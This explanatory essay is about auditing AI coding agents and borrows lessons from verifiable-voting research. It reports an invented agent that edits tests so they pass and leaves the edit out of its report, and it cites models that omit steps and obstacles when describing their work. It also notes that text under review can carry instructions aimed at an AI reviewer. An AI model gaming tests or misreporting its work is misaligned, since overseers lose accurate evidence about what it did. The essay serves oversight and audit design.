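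The exercise took six people about a day a week for three months. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the hostile approach added to what careful neutral readers would have found. DeepMind had also listed some weaknesses itself. But a supportive reader can easily overlook a gap like the missing examples behind a central claim.

An audit agreement can build a smaller version of this into every package, as a required section of contrary evidence that the auditor selects. In the invented case, a developer that claimed a rate of 0.8% would have to print the following beside its argument:

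- The 10,000 runs that timed out had a tampering rate of 5%.
- The agent's closing message in run 31,207 did not mention the edit to the test.
- A customer measured a rate of 4% on its own projects.

The developer could reply to each item but not edit or remove it, and the strongest item would also appear on the first page. The auditor should choose these items before reading the developer's account of its own weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to form their own view of the weakest steps first, and to work alone before discussing them, so that neither the developer nor a confident colleague decides what they focus on.

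An auditor can also curate evidence, for example by choosing vivid but unusual failures. Each item the auditor presents therefore needs the same kind of link as the developer's claims, and a figure for how common it is. An alarming log is worth printing even if it is the only one in 60,000 runs, but the report should say how rare it is.

### Who should write the summary

The auditee knows the system best and has the most to gain from a flattering account. It should write the claim and the argument, because it must answer for them, but someone else should summarise what the auditor found.

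The auditor should write that summary and draft it before seeing any summary from the auditee. An independent writer can also choose a structure that suits the reader's question. In its May 2026 report on AI agents inside four companies, METR grouped the facts under means, motive and opportunity. The agents plausibly had all three for running without permission on a small scale, but lacked the means to make this very hard to stop. Readers can therefore see which fact would have to change for the danger to grow. An auditor who depends on the company's goodwill may still soften the wording, so outsiders with access to the evidence should be able to follow the summary's links and check the wording against it.

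There are good reasons to be careful about letting an AI model write the summary, though it will be tempting because a model can read far more than a human reviewer. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken in a task, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

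GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, had a related fault. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For example, such a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing.

Those tests concern agents that describe their own work. Summarising another agent's logs is a somewhat different job, but the same fault would do a lot of damage there. If 2,000 of the 60,000 logs failed to open and the model did not mention it, the auditor would believe that the model had read them all. The auditor's own software should therefore count how many logs the model opened and how much of each it received, instead of relying on the model's account.

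A sensible division of labour is to let models search, sort and draft the index, and have a person write every sentence of the finding after opening the records it cites. This takes a day or two for a one-page, 20-sentence summary.

### Testing the AI reader

Evidence on how accurately models read long agent transcripts is patchy. In the Hugging Face investigation, the model that searched for falsified entries missed several. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, one of the better models flagged only about half the altered records. Both tasks involved spotting falsification, which is harder than noticing that an agent edited a test file. An auditor therefore can't infer from either result how well a model will do on the coding agent's logs, and has to measure that directly.

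One way is to plant known events. The auditor adds 50 logs with confirmed tampering to the copies the model will read, and removes them from the count afterwards. Suppose the model finds 30 of the 50, and also flags 540 genuine cases that a person then confirms. On its own, 540 out of 60,000 is 0.9%, which would support the developer's claim. But a model that finds 60% of planted cases has probably missed many real ones, and the better estimate is

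540 / 0.6 = 900

With only 50 planted logs, the model's true success rate could be from about 46% to 72%, so the number of tampered runs is probably between 750 and 1,170. Even the low end exceeds the 1% limit of 600.

This works only if the planted cases are about as hard to find as the real ones. If the auditor plants only deleted tests, which are easy to spot, the model might find 45 of the 50. The estimate would then drop to 600, because the test would not have measured how often the model misses a rewritten answer. Real cases from other projects are better than ones an auditor invents quickly.

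Another check is to use two models from different developers, neither of them the auditee, and compare what they find. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If the first model finds a cases, the second finds b, and m cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

ab / m

Suppose the models find 540 and 500 confirmed cases, with 300 in common. The estimate is 540 × 500 / 300 = 900, which is correct. But the formula assumes that the two models miss cases independently. If they tend to miss the same cases, their agreement can make a bad count look reliable. For example, if both detect deleted tests well and rewritten answers poorly, they might have 450 cases in common. The estimate would then be 600, and the two lists together would contain only 590 cases, a rate of 0.98%.

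The same comparison is useful for written summaries. Each model lists its main findings with links to the supporting records, and a person opens those records wherever the lists differ. Giving the models different instructions helps, such as asking one what the logs show and the other what would embarrass the developer.

Text from the auditee or its agent can also contain instructions aimed at an AI reviewer.

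A person reading a random sample of the runs that neither model flagged can catch the faults that the models share. In the example with 590 cases, 310 tampered runs remain among the other 59,410. A sample of 600 would contain about three of them on average, and would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one. If the models had missed only ten, that chance would be about 10%. Reading the sample takes 100 hours. The reader should not know the models' verdicts on any of the logs.

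The auditor should publish the results of these checks next to the tampering rate, including how many planted cases each model missed. A reader who knows that the model found 30 of 50 planted cases will be suitably cautious about the claim that "the search found no other incidents".

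## When the people relying on a proof cannot check it

As the mathematical guarantees against falsifying evidence get stronger, fewer people can usually tell what they guarantee. A careful reader can open run 31,207, see that the agent changed an expected date to 29 February 2026, which doesn't exist, and know that something is wrong. The same reader can't learn anything by looking at a Merkle root. Only specialists could find a flaw in a zero-knowledge proof, whereas a company director can follow a count of paper files.

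When the people relying on a proof cannot check it, an audit can fail in three ways. They may never run the check, so they miss tampering it would have exposed. They may hear that the check passed and take this as approval of the content. For example, all 60,000 of the coding agent's September logs would pass a hash check, including the 900 that record tampering, but a board that reads "100% of records verified" could easily conclude that the agent behaves well. Or the protection may make the evidence unreadable to everyone, for instance if someone loses a key.

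Researchers have tested this conflict most thoroughly in voting, where millions of people without technical training have to accept a result and the losing side has strong reason to doubt it.

### What Germany's Constitutional Court requires

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, 39 voting districts used electronic voting machines, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2009). The machines stored the votes only electronically and gave a summary of the result. After two complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) ruled that if an election uses voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the voting and the count "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

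The court gave its reasons in *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009). Rigging an election with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of detection, while a fault or deliberate change in a voting machine's software can affect far more votes and is hard to notice. Official experts can test the machines before an election, but the court held that this cannot make up for citizens' inability to check them. In its view, trust in an election is justified only if citizens can retrace the vote themselves.

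The court said that a voting machine could still meet the standard if it also recorded votes in some other way, and left open whether other technical methods might also meet it. It let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone could have manipulated them.

The rule comes from a constitutional principle about elections and does not bind private audits, but an auditor can borrow the idea of essential steps. In the invented case, a lay reader can follow how the runs are counted, how tampering is defined, how the sample is drawn and what happens in a single run, but needs an expert for the hashes that connect these steps.

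### Voters who did not look

A paper record helps only if people read it. A ballot-marking device prints a paper ballot from the choices a voter makes on a screen, and the voter then takes the ballot to a scanner. If malicious software prints the wrong name, a later audit of the paper will confirm the wrong vote, so only the voter can catch the error.

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how often voters notice altered printouts. The researchers set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants that they were testing a new kind of voting machine. The ballot had 13 contests from a recent real election, and the machines altered one of them on every printout.

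Ninety-one participants voted without any prompting. An observer saw 40% of them look at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. The researchers then tried several remedies with other participants:

| What the researchers added | Participants | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 6.7% |
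| A question at the scanner: had they reviewed each selection? | 31 | 12.9% |
| The same question, and a written list of whom to vote for | 21 | 85.7% |

Eleven of the 30 people in the test with the sign never noticed it. The last result is encouraging, but it comes from 21 people who were checking unfamiliar names the researchers had chosen at random. Voters might check a list of their own less carefully.

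Bernhard and colleagues also calculated how many complaints an attack would cause. Let m be the winner's margin as a share of all votes, and d the share of altered ballots that voters notice and correct. Switching a vote from one candidate to the other moves the margin by two, so an attacker needs altered ballots from a share m/2 of voters to get through. Because voters correct some of them, the attacker has to alter a larger share, m/(2(1 − d)). The share of all voters who complain is then

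a = md / (2(1 − d))

With a margin of 0.5% and d at 6.6%, a is 0.018%, or fewer than one voter in 5,000. With d at 86%, a is about one in 67. These figures assume the attacker picks victims at random. An attacker who targeted less attentive voters would cause fewer complaints.

Most voters can find errors on their printed ballots when they try. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum and colleagues, 2022), participants who were required to compare their altered ballots with a list made only four errors in 1,440 contests. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 108 people, in which most voters could check their ballots but did not. *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* (Appel) describes a study at a real polling place where half the voters did not inspect their printed ballots.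 The other half looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had 18 contests.

A low rate of checking does less harm when a failed check is proof in itself. A voter who complains about a misprint cannot prove it, so officials cannot rule out that the voter is mistaken or lying. But suppose the coding agent's developer gives customers a signed receipt for every run, promising to log it, and then leaves 400 runs out of the log. If customers check one receipt in a hundred, chosen at random, they have a 98% chance of checking at least one of the 400. The developer's signature on that receipt then proves the omission to anyone. A developer that knew which customers never check could still leave out only their runs, so having customers' software check every receipt automatically is safer.

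### Voters who could not finish

Cryptographers have designed voting systems that let voters confirm afterwards that the count includes their vote, without revealing how they voted. The Center for Civic Design's *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* (2024) reports that early work on these systems focused on the technology and not on the voter's experience.

A team at Rice University published one of the first thorough usability tests in 2014. Thirty-seven people in Houston each voted with three systems, on a ballot with 27 choices. Helios is a website that encrypts the ballot and gives the voter a tracking code. With Prêt à Voter, the voter shreds the list of candidates, scans the marked part of the ballot and keeps a receipt. Scantegrity II uses a special pen that reveals a code beside each choice, and the voter copies down the codes to check online later.

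Participants successfully cast only 58% of their ballots, and many who failed believed they had voted. Other voting methods tested in the same laboratory had often reached 100%. With Scantegrity II, only one person copied all 27 codes correctly.

In *From Error to Error*, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues reanalyzed the data to see what had gone wrong. The most common error with Helios was encrypting the ballot but not logging in to cast it. With the other two systems, it was forgetting to scan the ballot. Participants failed to verify their vote 53% of the time, usually because they had never cast one.

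The test measured only usability, because its versions of Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II had no working security. The researchers had to build them from published descriptions that left out many details, so some of the confusion may have come from the researchers' own choices. In a real election, poll workers might also have caught some of the mistakes, but a participant who wrongly believed they had voted would have had no reason to ask for help.

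Acemyan and colleagues thought better design could remove most of these errors. One idea, in *How Hard Can It Be to Place a Ballot*, is to put the scanner inside an ordinary-looking ballot box, so that voters scan the ballot by dropping it in. In 2022 the Rice team published *Summative Usability Assessments of STAR-Vote*, whose title describes another verifiable system as "empirically proven to be easy to use". Strong security therefore does not have to be hard to use. But a voter who drops a ballot into such a box may still not know what the cryptography guarantees.

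Users of AI evaluation tools have a similar problem. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of work at OpenMined, draws on interviews and workshops with AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and researchers between 2021 and 2023. Even when secure enclaves worked as intended, participants struggled to interpret the enclaves' low-level guarantees and were unsure how the agreed rules would be enforced. The account gives no figures, and the screens it proposes for non-technical users were prototypes.

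### Results that nobody could open

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading society of cryptographers, lost the result of an election in 2025 because the encryption protecting the votes also kept the IACR from reading the total. Its members were due to vote through Helios from 13 October to 14 November for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Helios can add up encrypted votes without decrypting any of them. Trustees then combine their keys to decrypt the total.

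The association required all three trustees' keys so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or learn the result. One trustee lost a key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that obtaining or verifying the result was now technically impossible (statement in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*). The trustee resigned, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

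Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) explains that the association decided to rerun the election with any two of the three keys being enough. A 1979 method for splitting a secret this way uses the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the secret is 7. The organiser picks a random slope, such as 3, and gives the three trustees the values of 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two trustees can work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. One trustee cannot, because lines with many different values at x = 0 pass through the same point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three trustees, the organiser uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

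Readers of Schneier's blog noticed that the new rule gave up the original protection, since two trustees could now collude. One of them suggested five trustees, any three of whom could open the result. If each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key, the rules compare as follows:

| Keys required | Trustees who must collude to open votes early | Lost keys that block the result | Chance of a blocked result |
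|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% |

These figures are too optimistic if the keys can all fail for the same reason. That seems to have happened in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, which could not count 2,048 electronic votes in the national referendum of 8 March 2026. About 10,300 citizens living abroad could vote electronically, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) reports that the canton had three USB keys and could read none of them. According to the official statement it quotes, the encrypted votes were unaffected.

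In SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*, the head of the canton's government says that the votes probably could not be counted and that the voters' political rights had been violated. The canton suspended electronic voting until the end of the year, just before it was to open the system to 30% of voters. The cause was unclear. One security expert suspected an overlooked expiry date, and prosecutors opened a case on suspicion of electoral fraud.

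An audit needs a recovery plan for the same reason. If the developer encrypts the September logs, it should divide the key among people in different organisations, who store their shares on different kinds of device. The key holders should practise opening a dummy log before the first run and again halfway through the month. Basel reported its problem during a preparatory step three days before the referendum, too late to ask everyone to vote again. The agreement should also treat a log that nobody can open as missing, or the developer could protect itself by losing a key.

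### Whether expert checking is enough

Encrypted web traffic is the best example for those who think that experts can check evidence on everyone's behalf. Most people don't know how a browser confirms that it has reached their bank, and they don't need to, because the browser checks the site's certificate on every visit and warns them if something is wrong.

This works partly because users, not banks, choose the browser, and because several browser makers compete. In an AI audit, the developer often chooses the expert, who may check the evidence once and mention a failure deep in a long report. The browser also confirms only something narrow, which people can still misread. A valid certificate shows that the connection is encrypted and leads to the named site, but a fraudulent shop can have one too.

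The opposing view is that evidence must directly persuade the people who rely on it, such as a judge, a board or the public. The German court's ruling supports this where a decision binds people who had no say in choosing the experts. But the experiments with printed ballots show that a check gives people little protection if they are free to skip it. Evidence that persuades a lay reader can also be false. A printout of the developer's own summary would be easier to follow than any proof, but the developer could also falsify it more easily.

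Experts can reasonably do the calculations if the people relying on the result can bring in experts of their own. That requires the auditor to publish the checking program, its source code and the rules it follows, so that another team can write a second program from the rules alone. Suppose each of three programs has a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if they all copied the same faulty code. Each program should also have to reject a few deliberately damaged packages, to rule out a checker that always reports success.

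Confidentiality can make evaluators' judgements harder to check. In the double-blind test described by OpenMined, Google DeepMind could not see its model's responses, so it could not directly check whether the evaluators had judged them correctly. A second evaluator with access to the prompts and responses could check a sample of those judgements.

Lay readers can take part in the steps that don't need an expert. A board member could roll the dice that select the sample, or name a run and watch the auditor open its log beside the matching change in the customer's code. Someone could also change one character in a copy of a log and see the copy fail the check.

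Software should compare the full hashes in such a demonstration, because people comparing them by eye may look only at the first eight of the 64 characters. A forger could match those eight after about four billion attempts, which a modern graphics card can make in about a second.

### A statement that a board can use

Most directors will see only the auditor's statement, so it has to prevent them from mistaking an intact record for good behaviour. Suppose the board of a bank is deciding whether the coding agent may change the bank's software without a person's approval. The auditor could write:

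> The developer's claim that its coding agent tampered with tests in fewer than 1% of runs in September is false. We found tampering in 900 of 60,000 runs, or 1.5%. The number of runs matches the computing provider's own list. Each night, an outside organisation received a digital fingerprint of that day's logs, and these fingerprints show that the logs have not changed since. Two of our staff read the logs of all 900 runs. They also read 1,500 of the others, chosen at random, and found no tampering. There is about a 1 in 20 chance that they would have found none even if 120 other runs had involved tampering. The fingerprints do not show whether the agent behaved well or whether the logs were accurate when the developer's software wrote them. We relied on the developer's signed records to identify the model. We did not test the model that replaced it on 1 October, or look for runs on computers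 outside the provider's list. We advise you to require a person's approval for every change the agent makes to a test, and to ask for new results from the model you will use before you relax that rule. If you name any September run, we will open its log in front of you.

The statement begins with the answer because some directors will read no further. It puts the limits next to the checks they apply to, and it gives the board something to do about the untested model. The auditor should try the statement on about ten people who have not worked on the audit. If several of them say that the fingerprints prove the agent is safe, the auditor should rewrite the paragraph about fingerprints.

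### What each design gives up

A simple design leaves more ways to cheat, while a strong one leaves more for readers to take on trust:

| Design | What a lay reader can follow | What the design loses |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor reads a random sample of ordinary logs | Nearly every step | It cannot show that nobody edited the logs beforehand |
| A hash chain with nightly outside timestamps | An outsider received a fingerprint each night | The developer could keep a second version of the log |
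| A Merkle tree with several witnesses | Named organisations signed the same fingerprint | Readers must trust software to check the proofs, and someone must confirm that the witnesses are independent |
| A test in a secure enclave | Who chose the test and what it found | Outsiders may be unable to see the prompts or the model, and must trust the hardware |
| A zero-knowledge proof | The claim and the names of those who checked the proof | Almost everyone depends on specialists, and the cost is too high for large models |

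Encryption adds the risk of a lost key to any of these designs. The sensible choice is the simplest design that blocks the cheating the auditee could realistically attempt. For the September logs, that would be a Merkle tree with witnesses, the provider's list of runs and a random sample that people read. A zero-knowledge proof would add little, because the dispute is about whether the agent changed the tests, and a reader can see that in the logs.
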